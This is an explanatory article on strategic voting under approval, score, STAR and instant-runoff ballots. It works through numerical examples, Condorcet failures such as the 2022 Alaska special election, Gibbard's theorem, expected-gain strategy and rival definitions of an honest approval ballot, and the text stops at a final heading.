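# Strategic voting under score and approval ballots

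## How do approval, score and ranked-choice ballots work, and what is a strategic vote?

A voting method consists of a ballot, which determines what voters can write down, and a rule for choosing a winner from the ballots. Strategic voting means taking the candidates' chances into account when marking the ballot, to get the best result one can expect. The most familiar form occurs in elections where each voter names one candidate, and supporters of a third party with little chance of winning often vote for whichever major candidate they dislike less.

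Under approval voting, each voter supports as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. Under score voting, also known as range or evaluative voting, each voter grades every candidate on a fixed scale, and the candidate with the highest total wins. Both systems let a voter support a weak favourite and a stronger compromise candidate at the same time. The voter must still decide how much support to give the candidates between their favourite and least favourite, and the best choice depends on who can win.

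Instant-runoff voting (IRV), which most Americans call ranked-choice voting, is the better-known alternative in the United States. San Francisco adopted it in 2004, and Maine and Alaska have since used it statewide. Approval voting has a much shorter U.S. record, mostly from city elections in Fargo, North Dakota, and St. Louis, Missouri.

### One electorate, five counts

Suppose 100 voters choose among A, B and C. Forty rank the candidates A, B, C from best to worst, 35 rank them C, B, A, and 25 rank them B, A, C. B is the first choice of the fewest voters, but nobody ranks B last.

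Plurality voting asks each voter for one name, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Here that is A, with 40.

Under IRV, voters rank the candidates. If no candidate has a majority of first places, the one with the fewest is eliminated, and each of those ballots goes to the next candidate ranked on it. This repeats until someone has a majority. In the example, B is eliminated with 25 first places, all 25 ballots move to A, and A beats C by 65 to 35.

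Under approval voting, the result depends on both the voters' rankings and how many candidates each voter approves. If everyone casts a bullet vote, approving only their first choice, the totals match plurality and A wins. If everyone approves their top two, B wins with approvals from all 100 voters. If the same share of each camp approves its second choice, B overtakes A once that share passes 30%.

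Score voting needs still more information. Suppose everyone gives 5 to their favourite and 0 to their last choice. If second choices get a 1, A beats B by 225 points to 200, but if they get a 2, B wins by 275 to 250.

STAR voting ("Score Then Automatic Runoff"), invented in 2014, adds a runoff to score voting. *STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction* (Wolk, Quinn and Ogren, 2023), which recommends the method, describes the rules. Voters grade candidates from 0 to 5, and the two with the highest totals go into the runoff. Each ballot then counts as one full vote for whichever finalist it grades higher, or as "no preference" if it grades them equally. In both score examples, the finalists are A and B. B wins the runoff by 60 to 40 because C's supporters grade B above A, and it no longer matters whether they gave B a 1 or a 2.

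| Method and ballots | Count | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A 40, C 35, B 25 | A |
| IRV | B out; A 65, C 35 | A |
| Approval, one candidate each | A 40, C 35, B 25 | A |
| Approval, two candidates each | B 100, A 65, C 35 | B |
| Score, second choice gets 1 | A 225, B 200, C 175 | A |
| Score, second choice gets 2 | B 275, A 250, C 175 | B |
| STAR, second choice gets 1 or 2 | Runoff: B 60, A 40 | B |

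### The Condorcet winner and the centre squeeze

In head-to-head contests, B would beat A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35. A candidate who would beat every rival head-to-head is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, the eighteenth-century founder of voting theory, who thought such a candidate should win. An election may have no Condorcet winner, because majority preferences can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Such cycles are rare in practice. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, found a Condorcet winner in all but two of 538 ranked elections in the United States.

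C loses to both rivals head-to-head, which makes C the Condorcet loser. Plurality can elect such a candidate. In a 21-voter example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, the plurality winner has eight first places, and the other 13 voters rank that candidate last. Barring ties, IRV and STAR cannot elect a Condorcet loser, because their winner must beat another candidate in a final pairing.

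IRV can still miss the Condorcet winner, as it does with B. Voting theorists use the term "centre squeeze" for the elimination of a broadly liked candidate who has too few first places. *The center squeeze effect*, published by the Center for Election Science, which campaigns for approval voting, traces the name to the candidates on either side, who take most of the first-choice support and leave the centrist little. IRV counts a ballot's second choice only after eliminating its first. Because C survives to the last round, the count never reaches the 35 ballots on which C's supporters put B above A. *The Australian Vote* (2025) proves that IRV always elects a Condorcet winner who has more than a third of the first places, either at the start or through later transfers. B would therefore have won with 34 supporters instead of 25.

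Alaska's special election for the US House in August 2022 came close to the 40/35/25 pattern. The Democrat Mary Peltola won 40% of first-place votes, and two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich, won 31% and 29%. Begich was eliminated, and Peltola beat Palin by 91,266 votes to 86,026. Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, used the ballot records to calculate that in head-to-head contests Begich would have beaten Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451 and Palin by 101,217 to 63,618.

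Clelland (2023), in *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election*, modelled the same election under approval and STAR voting. For approval, Clelland assumed that an equal share of every group with a second choice would approve it. Begich overtakes Peltola once that share reaches about 36%. Clelland converts this to 1.36 approvals per ballot, which looks too high because 56,309 of the 188,582 voters ranked only one candidate. Including them lowers the average to about 1.25. Clelland thought Peltola would probably have won anyway, given how few candidates voters had approved in Fargo and St. Louis. Under STAR, Begich needed only to reach the runoff to win, and an average of 1.88 stars from the voters who ranked him second would have guaranteed him a place in it. Clelland thought he would almost certainly have won under STAR.

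Failures of this kind are uncommon. Clelland cites a database of 182 American IRV elections from 2004 to 2022 that contains two: Alaska and the 2009 mayoral race in Burlington, Vermont. In Burlington, the last three candidates had 3,294, 2,981 and 2,554 votes, and the third, the Democrat Andy Montroll, was eliminated even though he was the Condorcet winner. McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?*, add two other cases, a 2021 council election in Moab, Utah, which filled more than one seat, and a mayoral race in Hunters Hill, Australia. Incomplete rankings may also narrow the gap between IRV and Condorcet methods. McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, simulated electorates from American survey data and found that IRV winners were further from the median voter than Condorcet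 winners, but that the difference largely disappeared when many simulated voters ranked only some of the candidates.

Some people dispute that failing to elect the Condorcet winner is a fault. *Why the Condorcet criterion is less important than it seems*, by FairVote, a group that campaigns for IRV, uses the Burlington election to argue that the criterion matters less than critics suppose. Graham-Squire and McCune point out that Peltola's supporters would surely have protested if Begich had won, because their own candidate had the most first-place votes.

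### Satisfaction as a number

Head-to-head majorities don't reflect how strongly each voter prefers one candidate to another. Theorists represent this with utility, a number for how satisfied a voter would be if a given candidate won. The utilitarian winner is the candidate with the highest total utility across all voters.

If the grades in the example are treated as utilities, A is the utilitarian winner when a second choice is worth 1, and B is when it is worth 2. If a second choice is worth only a half, B's total falls to 162.5, below even C's 175. B is the Condorcet winner in all three cases because the rankings don't change. McCune and Wilson note that a Condorcet winner can have the lowest total utility of all the candidates. The two ideals can therefore conflict, and rankings alone cannot show when they do.

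Researchers cannot measure utilities from real ballots, so they usually assign them in simulations. McCune and Wilson place voters and candidates on a line or a plane and assume that voters get more utility from candidates closer to them. With three candidates and complete rankings, IRV elected the candidate with the lowest total utility in 0.19% of elections where voters clustered around a single centre on a line. The figure rose to 21.2% in a sharply polarized electorate on a plane, where about a third of voters ranked only one candidate.

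When everyone votes honestly, score voting tends to elect the utilitarian winner, the candidate who gives voters the most total satisfaction, but not always, because the ballot limits how much satisfaction a voter can express. In simulations by Wolk and colleagues, honest voters under STAR stretch their utilities to fill the scale from 0 to 5. A voter with mild opinions then has the same weight as a voter with a great deal at stake, even though the result affects the second voter's satisfaction far more.

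### Honest, strategic, sincere and insincere ballots

An honest voter marks the ballot based only on their own feelings about the candidates, while a strategic voter also considers each candidate's chances of winning. The difference is in how the voter chooses the marks, so a strategic voter may well cast the same ballot as an honest one.

On a sincere approval ballot, a voter who approves a candidate also approves every candidate they like better. A voter who prefers B to A and A to C can sincerely approve B alone or both B and A. Approving A without B would be insincere, as is any ballot that gives a candidate more support than another whom the voter prefers. This voter can't use sincerity to choose between the two sincere ballots, and theorists disagree about which of them is the honest one.

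C's supporters in the example show why the two distinctions must be kept separate. They can see that A, their last choice, is about to win and B could win instead. Under plurality, 16 of them can elect B by voting for B instead of C. Under IRV, only six need to switch. If those six rank B first, C is eliminated with 29 first places to B's 31, the remaining C ballots transfer to B, and B beats A by 60 to 40. Under both rules, the voters who switch must put B above C, their favorite, so their ballots are insincere.

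With approval ballots, if everyone starts with a bullet vote, 16 of C's supporters must again change their ballots, but they only have to approve B in addition to C. This ballot is both strategic and sincere. With score ballots on which second choices get a 1, seven of C's supporters can elect B by raising B's score from 1 to 5. This is exaggeration, which means giving a top or bottom score to a candidate whom the voter places in between. These voters now appear to like B as much as C, which misstates the strength of their preferences but doesn't reverse any of them. Nine voters could get the same result by raising B's score only to 4, which would still show C as their favourite.

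A's supporters could of course answer by cutting B from 1 to 0, which is also exaggeration and also sincere.

### Gibbard's theorem

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that no voting method can spare every voter these calculations by guaranteeing them a ballot that is best whatever the others do, if three or more candidates can win and no voter is a dictator who can impose any result they like. The theorem assumes that chance plays no part in the count. If officials instead draw one ballot at random and elect the favourite named on it, naming your true favourite is always best, but few people would want to choose a government that way. With only two candidates, voting for the one you prefer is always best.

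Suppose a voter in an approval election ranks the candidates B, A, C, and ties go to the candidate whose name comes first in the alphabet. If the other ballots give A and B 50 approvals each and C 30, approving only B elects B, while approving both A and B creates a tie, which A wins. If the other ballots instead give C 50 approvals, A 49 and B 30, approving only B lets C win, while approving both A and B creates a tie between A and C, which A wins. No ballot is best in both situations, so the voter needs to know or guess how everyone else will vote.

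Gibbard's proof covers graded ballots as well as ranked ones, although many famous impossibility results in voting theory concern rankings. The proof is about what he called a game form, which is a list of the moves open to each player and a rule that assigns an outcome to every combination of moves. A game form does not specify what the players want. A ranking, a set of approvals and a column of grades all count as moves. A grade carries more information than a rank, but if anything, the finer scale gives a voter more moves to choose between.

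The theorem establishes that under each of these methods some voter, in some situation, lacks an always-best ballot. It does not establish how often such situations arise, how many voters have to act together, how much they gain, or whether they must rank or grade someone above their favourite, so some methods may still suffer more than others. C's supporters, for example, faced quite different demands on that last point under IRV and under approval voting. A method violates Gibbard's condition whether it rewards strategy in one election out of a million or in every election. Wolk and colleagues argue that critics should therefore measure how often and how badly a method fails, as well as asking whether it can fail. They prefer STAR, but that is no reason to doubt them on this point.

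## When does an honest score ballot achieve less than an exaggerated one?

Gibbard's theorem rules out a ballot that is best whatever the other voters do. But a voter who has seen some polls can judge which close finishes are likely, and that is enough to work out a best ballot.

One ballot changes the winner only if two candidates are so nearly tied for first place that it decides between them. The chance of this for a given pair is the pair's pivot probability. In a large election it is tiny for every pair, but only the ratios matter, because shrinking all the probabilities by the same factor leaves the best ballot unchanged. Write p(j,k) for the pivot probability of candidates j and k, and U(j) for the voter's utility if j wins. The expected gain from giving j full support instead of none is then

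G(j) = the sum, over every rival k, of p(j,k) × [U(j) − U(k)]

Each term is the chance of swinging the election between j and k, multiplied by what the voter gains or loses from having j instead of k. The voter should support j if the sum is positive and not if it is negative. In *Behavioral Heterogeneity Under Approval and Plurality Voting*, Lehtinen (2010) credits the formula to a 1979 paper by Samuel Merrill.

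A voter has utilities of 10 for A, 6 for B and 0 for C. Supporting A can only help this voter and supporting C can only hurt, but supporting B can do either. The voter loses 4 if that support takes the win from A and gains 6 if it takes the win from C. If an A–B tie is three times as likely as a B–C tie, full support for B yields 3 × (6 − 10) + 1 × (6 − 0) = −6, taking the chance of a B–C tie as the unit. If the two ties are equally likely, it yields −4 + 6 = 2. The voter breaks even when an A–B tie is one and a half times as likely as a B–C tie. The chance of an A–C tie doesn't matter, since B's score has no effect on that contest.

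An honest voter gives B 6 points out of 10, which has six tenths of the effect of full support.

| Score for B | A–B tie three times as likely as B–C | Both ties equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 (honest) | −3.6 | +1.2 |
| 10 | −6 | +2 |

The lowest score does better than the honest 6 in the first column, and the highest score does better in the second. Exaggerating is therefore not the same as bullet voting, since the best ballot in the second column gives full support to two candidates.

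The Center for Election Science's *Majority Criterion* applies the same three utilities to approval ballots under four sets of poll numbers. It advises the voter to approve both A and B if B and C poll at 50% and A at 30%, or if all three poll at 50%. If A and B poll at 50% and C at 30%, the voter should approve A alone. The Center also recommends approving A alone if A and C poll at 50% and B at 30%, and calls a vote for B in that case a harmless token. Under the formula, approving B is still worthwhile there because B is about as likely to catch A as to catch C, but the gain is close to nothing because B so rarely gets near the lead.

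FairVote bases its case against both methods on the possible loss from supporting B. Both methods violate later-no-harm, the criterion that support for a less-liked candidate can never hurt one the voter likes better. FairVote calls methods that violate it unworkable in seriously contested elections, and would keep them for surveys and private elections where people can be expected to vote honestly. The formula shows that this harm is real, but also that withholding support from B can do harm, because C may beat B.

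### Why the best score is at one end of the scale

The argument so far assumes that 6 points have exactly six tenths of the effect of 10, which is very nearly true in a large electorate. Suppose 100,000 other people have scored the candidates from 0 to 10. The gap between B's and C's totals could lie anywhere in a range of thousands of points, and C is practically as likely to lead by three points as by eight. Each extra point for B overturns one more of these possible leads, so each adds about the same chance of changing the winner. The voter's expected gain therefore rises or falls in a straight line as B's score goes up, so the best score for B is 10 if extra points help the voter and 0 if they hurt.

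The same holds when the voter has many candidates to score. Smith (2009) points out in *Range voting optimal strategy theorem* that finding the best score ballot is a linear programming problem, in which the voter maximizes a linear expression while keeping each score within fixed limits. Such a problem always has a solution in which every score is the highest or lowest allowed.

In the blog post *range voting harmful* (2024), the computer scientist David Eppstein also arrives at extreme scores, but for a voter who wants to avoid regret. Once the top two candidates are known, this voter wishes they had given 1 to the better of the two and 0 to the other. Regret is the total distance between those ideal scores and the actual ones. Expected regret is also linear in the scores, so the voter again uses only 0 and 1. A candidate gets 1 if they are more likely to be the better of the top two than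 the worse.

This rule uses only the order of the voter's preferences, so it can choose the wrong extreme for someone who cares about utility. If A and B are 1.2 times as likely as B and C to be the pair in contention, Eppstein's voter gives B a 0. With the same ratio, the expected-gain formula favors full support for B, with a gain of 1.2 × (−4) + 6 = 1.2, because the voter loses more utility when C beats B than when B beats A.

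### Strategic score voting as approval voting

If strategic voters use only the ends of the scale, they turn score voting into approval voting. In a voting equilibrium, each strategic voter's ballot is the best reply to the result that all the ballots together produce. The economists Núñez and Laslier proved that for any equilibrium in which some voters give middle scores, there is an equivalent one in which they cast only extreme ballots, with the same expected totals, pivot probabilities and likely winners. Score voting with any number of grades therefore has the same equilibrium winners as approval voting.

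Their proof treats a middle score as a mixture of extreme ones. If 100 voters each score A 10, B 6 and C 0, they add 1,000 points to A and 600 to B. The totals would be the same if 60 of them gave B 10 and the other 40 gave B 0. A middle score can be a best reply only for a voter who is indifferent between those two extreme ballots, since otherwise the better one would beat it. The 100 voters can therefore split 60 to 40 without any of them being worse off. The totals don't change, so no other voter has a reason to change their ballot.

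The theorem depends on a model of large elections that Roger Myerson and Robert Weber published in 1993. In this model:

- voters care only about who wins, and they all share the same estimates of the pivot probabilities;
- a ballot's chance of changing the winner from one candidate to another is proportional to the difference in points it gives them;
- ties among three or more candidates are negligible compared with ties between two;
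- a candidate with a lower expected total is much less likely to be in a tie for first place.

Núñez and Laslier found a similar equivalence between plurality and cumulative voting, in which each voter distributes a fixed number of points among the candidates. Strategic voters give all their points to one candidate, which amounts to a plurality vote. Finer grades therefore don't change the equilibria under either type of ballot. Approval voting can produce different equilibria from plurality because it lets voters give full support to several candidates at once.

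### Small electorates and other exceptions

With few voters, the effect of a score can jump suddenly instead of rising in a straight line. Smith (2005), in *Strategy in Range Voting and COAF voting systems*, gives an example with three voters and scores from 0 to 1. The third voter has utilities of 10 for A, 5 for B and 0 for C. This voter knows that the other two ballots' totals for A, B and C are either 1, 1.1 and 1, or 0, 1.1 and 1.2, but not which.

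Giving A 1 and B 0 elects A in the first case but C in the second. Giving both 1 elects B in both cases. A score of 0.5 for B is low enough to let A win in the first case and high enough for B to beat C in the second. If the cases are equally likely, this ballot has an expected utility of 7.5, compared with 5 for either extreme ballot. It is the honest ballot, although any score for B between 0.1 and 0.9 would have worked as well.

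In another of Smith's examples, the voter knows one of the other two ballots and treats the scores on the second as random. The voter's utilities are 1 for A, 0.832 for B and 0 for C. In 25 million simulated elections, giving B an honest 0.83 produced a higher average utility (0.8436) than giving B 0 (0.8359) or 1 (0.8354). The best score found was 0.58, which produced an average of 0.8512. With a second random voter and slightly different utilities, the ranking was similar, but the best score's lead over the better of the two extreme scores fell from about 0.015 to 0.004.

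Núñez and Laslier show that a middle score can be a voter's best reply even in equilibrium, if the electorate is small enough. In their example, seven voters score three candidates from 0 to 2, and one voter chooses at random among three ballots. Two of the others have utilities of 0, 6 and 1 for the candidates. If ties are broken by lot, either of these two can expect a utility of about 1.11 from giving their second choice 1 point, but only 1 from giving that candidate 0 or 2.

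All these examples depend on the voter being uncertain about the other ballots. Smith also proves that a voter who knows every other ballot can always do as well with an extreme ballot as with any other, even in a tiny electorate. The voter does this by giving the top score to their favorite among the candidates who can still win and to anyone they like better, and the bottom score to the rest.

In large electorates, a middle score is harmless if the expected gain from raising the candidate's score is exactly zero, because every score for that candidate is equally good. A voter may also care about more than who wins. Weber (1995), in *Approval Voting*, notes that the usual model assumes voters don't care about the size of the candidates' totals. Someone who wants a small party to finish with a respectable score has a reason to vote differently, and loses almost nothing by doing so if the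 party has no chance of winning.

### What to do without polls

A voter who knows nothing about the candidates' chances can treat all the pivot probabilities as equal. The expected gain from supporting a candidate is then proportional to that candidate's utility minus the average utility of all the candidates, so the best ballot gives full support to everyone above the average and none to anyone below it. In the example, the average is about 5.3, so B, at 6, gets full support. Weber thinks this fairly describes an election for officers of a professional society, where members may know the nominees but have no polls.

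Weber considers ballots chosen this way sincere because the voter takes no account of what others intend to do. In Lehtinen's simulations, voters who ignore the candidates' chances instead approve everyone above the midpoint between their favourite and their least favourite. The two rules always agree with three candidates, but with five they can differ. If the candidates are worth 10, 9, 8, 6 and 0 to a voter, the average is 6.6 and the midpoint is 5, so the voter approves the fourth candidate only under the midpoint rule.

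Smith extends the above-average rule to voters who have some idea of the candidates' chances. If the probability of a tie between two candidates is proportional to the product of their chances of winning, the voter should support every candidate whose utility to them is above the average for all candidates, weighted by their chances of winning. Smith traces this result to work by Hoffman, Merrill, and Brams and Fishburn in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

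Shentrup (2008), in *Range Voting "threshhold strategy" made easy*, works through an example from that year's Democratic presidential primary. The voter assigns Barack Obama a utility of 8 and a 45% chance of winning, Hillary Clinton 0 and 43%, and John Edwards 1 and 12%. The winner's expected utility is 0.45 × 8 + 0.43 × 0 + 0.12 × 1 = 3.72. The voter should therefore support the candidates they rate above 3.72, who are Obama and four candidates with almost no chance of winning, each rated 5 or more. Joe Biden, rated 3, should not get the voter's support.

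### How much an honest ballot loses

Shentrup also estimates how much effectiveness a voter loses by skipping these calculations. An honest score ballot is about 91% or more as effective as a perfectly strategic one with three candidates, and 80% or more with five. Shentrup takes these figures from a three-candidate study and a five-candidate study, but doesn't say who conducted them or how they measured effectiveness. Shentrup (2017), in *Sincere Score Voting is a good strategy*, repeats the estimate and adds the condition that the honest ballot must be normalized, or stretched to fill the whole scale. Even apart from strategy, a voter who writes 7, 6 and 5 instead of 10, 5 and 0 has only a fifth of the influence.

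The expected-gain formula makes an estimate of 91% or more believable for a race without clear front-runners. If all three ties are equally likely, full support for A is worth 4 + 10 = 14 to the voter in the example and full support for B is worth 2, so the best ballot fully supports both and is worth 16 more than not voting. The honest ballot is worth 14 + 1.2 = 15.2, or 95% of that, and a bullet vote for A is worth 88%.

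Polls can put an honest ballot at a much greater disadvantage. If only A and B can win, the best ballot puts 10 points between them and the honest one puts only 4, so the honest ballot achieves 40% as much. If the voter had rated B at 9, it would achieve 10% as much. Shentrup acknowledges that honesty is poor strategy when the voter likes both front-runners about equally. He suggests that the voter give the top score to the front-runner they prefer and to everyone they like better, give the bottom score to the other front-runner, and score the remaining candidates honestly. This achieves nearly as much as the best ballot, because the remaining candidates' scores will almost never affect the result.

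Shentrup also argues that some people may do better with score ballots than with approval ballots, because they would often misjudge whom to approve. That depends on how often they would be wrong. An honest 6 for B has the same expected value as approving B with 60% probability. The honest scorer therefore does as well as an approval voter who judges B correctly 60% of the time if B deserves support, but only 40% of the time if B doesn't. Voters with even a fair idea of who the front-runners are should be able to do better.

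In Eppstein's experience of polarized committees, the best strategy under score voting is so obvious that many people will use it, leaving those who score truthfully at a severe disadvantage. Eppstein would use score voting only where everyone wants the result to reflect the whole group's preferences, as may be true of some academic panels, and otherwise recommends approval voting or the Borda count, which awards points by rank. On how often voters actually exaggerate, *Range voting "Encourages honesty"?* describes a 2004 exit poll in which only about 26% of score ballots were approval-style.

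### When exaggeration changes the winner

Suppose 55 voters score A 10 and B 9, while 45 voters score B 10 and A 0. If everyone is honest, B wins by 945 points to 550. B's supporters can't exaggerate because they already use the full scale, but A's supporters can cut B's score from 9 to 0. If they all do, A wins by 550 to 450. A still wins if only 44 of the 55 do, because B's total falls to 549.

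With only two candidates, normalizing would remove the problem. A's supporters would stretch their scores to 10 and 0, and A would win without anyone thinking about strategy. The example therefore makes most sense with a third candidate, C, whom everyone scores 0. A's supporters then have an honest reason to score B at 9, and a strategic reason to keep B there if C is a real threat, since they lose only 1 if B beats A but 9 if C beats B. By the expected-gain formula, they should cut B to 0 only if an A–B tie is more than nine times as likely as a B–C tie.

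People disagree about which of the two results is better. More than half the voters prefer A to everyone else, and many people think that alone should decide an election. But if a point represents the same amount of satisfaction on every ballot, B is the utilitarian winner by a wide margin, because A's supporters would be almost as satisfied with B, while B's supporters would get their worst outcome if A won.

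The Center for Election Science tries to prove that the majority's favourite is not always the best candidate. In its example, 35% of voters rank the candidates X, Y, Z, 33% rank them Y, Z, X, and 32% rank them Z, X, Y. Suppose X is the best. If Y withdraws, 65% of voters prefer Z to X, although nobody has changed their mind. The Center argues that X must still be better than Z, so the majority is wrong. The same reasoning works if Y or Z is the best.

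The proof assumes that one of the three candidates is best and stays better than each rival whoever else is running. A defender of majority rule can reply that when majority preferences form a cycle, no candidate is best. The example also has little bearing on the 55/45 election, which has no such cycle. The strength of the minority's preference favours B there, but the Center's proof uses only rankings.

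Weber offers a better argument for B. A voter who has to choose a voting method before learning which camp they will belong to has a 55% chance of being one of A's supporters. Their expected utility is 5.5 if A wins and 9.45 if B wins, so they would want a method that elects B. Weber measures the strength of a voter's preference against the preferences the same voter might have in other elections, so the argument doesn't require comparing one person's satisfaction with another's.

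But Weber also concludes that no method for a single election can produce this result if all voters follow their own interests on the day. The majority will elect A, however slight its preference. Methods that make people save their votes for the contests they care about can do better, for example by giving each voter a limited number of votes to use over a series of elections, or by making voting costly. A's supporters might then stay out of a contest that matters little to them. Under ordinary score voting, B wins only if at least 12 of A's 55 supporters leave B's score at 9 even though lowering it would help A win.

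STAR voting decides between A and B in the majority's favour. If A's 55 supporters give A 5 stars and B 4, and B's 45 supporters give B 5 and A 0, B leads on points by 445 to 275, but A wins the runoff by 55 to 45. The Equal Vote Coalition's *Strategic STAR Voting?* says the first test of a voting method is whether voters can safely express an honest opinion. A's supporters can do so in this election, because A wins despite their 4 stars for B. But the runoff gives no weight to how strongly B's supporters object to A.

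## Which approval ballots are honest, and can a dishonest one be best?

A voter who ranks four candidates W, X, Y and Z from best to worst can mark an approval ballot in 16 ways. A ballot is sincere if, for each candidate the voter approves, they also approve everyone they like better. Five of the 16 ballots are sincere: the voter can approve nobody, W alone, W and X, all but Z, or everybody. Approving nobody or everybody has the same effect as not voting, which leaves three useful sincere ballots.

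The political scientist Steven Brams and the mathematician Peter Fishburn, whose work started most of the academic study of approval voting, saw little harm in leaving voters this choice. They cared about whether voters would ever need a ballot with a gap.

### The favourite and the last choice

Adding the voter's favourite to a ballot that omits that candidate never hurts the voter and sometimes helps. No other candidate's total changes, so the result changes only if the favourite was one vote behind the leader and now shares first place, or was tied for first and now wins outright. Either change can only improve the voter's prospects. The same reasoning in reverse shows that the voter should never approve their last choice. Brams and Fishburn (1978) proved both results without assuming anything about what the voter expects others to do.

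With three candidates, the voter's only remaining decision is whether to approve the second choice. The ballot is sincere either way, so the voter never needs an insincere one.

With four candidates, the argument leaves four ballots: W; W and X; W, X and Y; and W and Y, which skips X. Laslier and Sanver (2010), in *The Basic Approval Voting Game*, show that the argument can't rule out any more, because each remaining ballot is better than any given alternative in some situation. As more candidates stand, more of the remaining ballots skip someone. With ten candidates, 256 ballots include the favourite and leave out the last choice, and only nine of them are sincere.

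### Voters who sort the candidates into two classes

Suppose a voter likes W and X equally and dislikes Y and Z equally. W and X are both favourites and Y and Z are both last choices, so by the argument above the voter should approve only W and X, whatever the polls show. This doesn't contradict Gibbard's theorem, which concerns methods that have to work for voters with any preferences. Under plurality, the same voter would have to guess whether W or X had the better chance of winning.

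If every voter has only two classes of candidates, the candidate with the most approvals also can't lose to anyone head-to-head. Anyone who prefers W to Y approves W and not Y, and anyone indifferent between them approves both or neither. W's lead over Y in approvals therefore equals W's margin over Y in a two-way contest.

Brams and Fishburn also proved that approval voting never gives voters with three classes a reason to vote insincerely. For voters with four or more classes, they proved that no method of the kind they compared guarantees this. They compared only methods in which voters mark names without ranking them, and which differ in how many names a voter may mark. Their claim that approval voting is the most sincere and most strategyproof system therefore does not cover IRV or score voting.

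They expected many voters to have only two or three classes when few candidates are running. Niemi (1984), in *The Problem of Strategic Behavior under Approval Voting*, called the two-class assumption contrived and empirically unlikely. The assumption does seem to fit poorly for a voter who loves one candidate, accepts a second and fears a third.

A voter can still choose to act as if there were only two classes of candidates. The blogger eigentaylor (2025), in *Is Approval Voting Strategyproof?*, suggests settling on a set of acceptable candidates and aiming only for one of them to win. The best ballot for that goal approves exactly that set, regardless of the polls. But eigentaylor acknowledges that deciding whom to call acceptable is still a strategic choice. A supporter of Ralph Nader in 2000 could have accepted Nader alone or both Nader and Al Gore, and only the second goal had a realistic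 chance of success.

### The dispute over where to draw the line

Lehtinen describes a claim, based on Brams and Fishburn's work, that approval voting makes strategic voting unnecessary because ballots with gaps are extremely rare. Niemi thought this depended on a generous use of the word "sincere". A voter who thinks only W is fit for office might still approve W, X and Y to keep Z out. Brams and Fishburn would count that ballot as sincere because it has no gaps, even though the voter disapproves of X and Y.

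Niemi therefore separated approving of a candidate from voting for one. The *Handbook on Approval Voting* (Laslier and Sanver, 2010) explains that his voters rank the candidates and also have a private opinion of whether each is acceptable. The best cutoff on the ballot depends on who can win, so it need not match the voter's private cutoff between acceptable and unacceptable candidates. Niemi concluded that having several sincere ballots "almost begs voters to behave strategically". He also found a condition under which strategic voters can always elect the Condorcet winner, but some of them may have to vote for candidates they disapprove of.

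Brams and Fishburn replied in 1985. In *Voting Procedures* (2002), they summarize the exchange and say that the result should depend on where voters draw the line between approved and unapproved candidates, because this makes approval voting more responsive to voters' preferences than methods that allow them less leeway. The mathematicians Donald Saari and Jill Van Newenhizen renewed the criticism in 1988, objecting that voters' rankings don't determine who wins an approval election, even if every ballot is sincere. Brams, Fishburn and Samuel Merrill again answered that voters' freedom to choose where to draw the line was a good thing.

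The 100-voter electorate from the first section illustrates the dispute. A wins if everyone approves one candidate, and B wins if everyone approves two, although all the ballots are sincere and the rankings are the same. Only C cannot win, because the 65 voters who rank C last should never approve C. C can therefore get no more than 35 approvals, while A has at least 40.

Brams and Remzi Sanver later worked out which candidates can win when voters have strict rankings, approve their favourite, leave out their last choice and leave no gaps. A candidate has no chance of winning only if the voters who rank some rival first and the candidate last outnumber those who prefer the candidate to that rival. Most candidates can win, and in some electorates even the Condorcet loser can.

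Whether this openness is a virtue depends on why voters set their approval cutoff where they do. If A's supporters approve B because they like B nearly as much as A, their ballots contain information that rankings leave out. If they approve B because they saw a poll and fear C will win, the extra approvals mostly reflect the poll. An approval ballot looks the same in both cases. Brams and Fishburn had the first kind of voter in mind, and Niemi had the second.

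Niemi was right that choosing among sincere ballots can be strategic. But this choice is less demanding than voting strategically under plurality, since voters never have to abandon their favourite under approval voting. His criticism also applies well beyond approval voting. Laslier and Sanver point out that if a voter's private verdicts are largely independent of their ranking, any strategy based on the ranking may produce results largely unrelated to those verdicts.

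### Rival definitions of honesty

Researchers who want a single honest ballot have proposed several rules. One is to approve every candidate whose utility is above the average, which is also the best strategy for a voter without polls. *Sincere Voting with Cardinal Preferences* (2007) argues for this rule by defining honest voting as what remains when the conditions for strategic voting disappear. As they disappear, the best approval ballot approaches the above-average one. Another rule is to approve every candidate above the midpoint between the voter's best and worst candidates. A stricter rule would be to approve only the favourite and treat any further approval as strategic.

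These rules can each give the same voter a different ballot. If W, X, Y and Z are worth 10, 9, 6 and 0 to the voter, the average is 6.25 and the midpoint is 5. The average rule selects W and X, the midpoint rule adds Y, and the favourite-only rule selects only W. Each ballot is best under a different set of polls.

| Front-runners in the polls | Best ballot | Single-ballot rule that calls it honest |
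|---|---|---|
| W and X | W | Favourite only |
| X and Y | W and X | Above average |
| Y and Z | W, X and Y | Above midpoint |

Under the no-gaps definition, the voter's best ballot is honest in all three cases, and approval voting looks immune to strategy. Under any of the other three definitions, the best ballot is dishonest in two of the three cases, and approval voting looks as open to strategy as Niemi feared. The voter's preferences, the polls and the best ballots are the same under all four definitions. A claim that voters are usually honest under approval voting therefore means little without a stated definition of honesty.

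Some definitions of an honest ballot require more than a ranking or a set of utilities. Scheuerman, Mattei and colleagues (2020), in *Heuristic Strategies in Uncertain Approval Voting Environments*, call a ballot completely truthful if the voter approves every candidate with positive utility, and count all other ballots as strategic, even those without gaps. This definition comes close to Niemi's idea of private approval. Unlike the average and midpoint rules, it needs a meaningful zero, a utility at which a candidate is neither good nor bad.

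By contrast, Wolitzky's (2009) condition of "strong sincerity" has voters approve the candidates they prefer to the result they would expect if they abstained. Suppose there are two front-runners with equal chances. If they are W and X, our voter expects a utility of 9.5 from abstaining and approves only W. If they are X and Y, the voter expects 7.5 and approves W and X. If they are Y and Z, the voter expects 3 and approves all but Z. These are the best ballots in the table. But a voter must know something about how everyone else intends to vote to find them, so most people would call this good strategy, even if the resulting ballot is sincere.

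### When the best ballot skips a candidate

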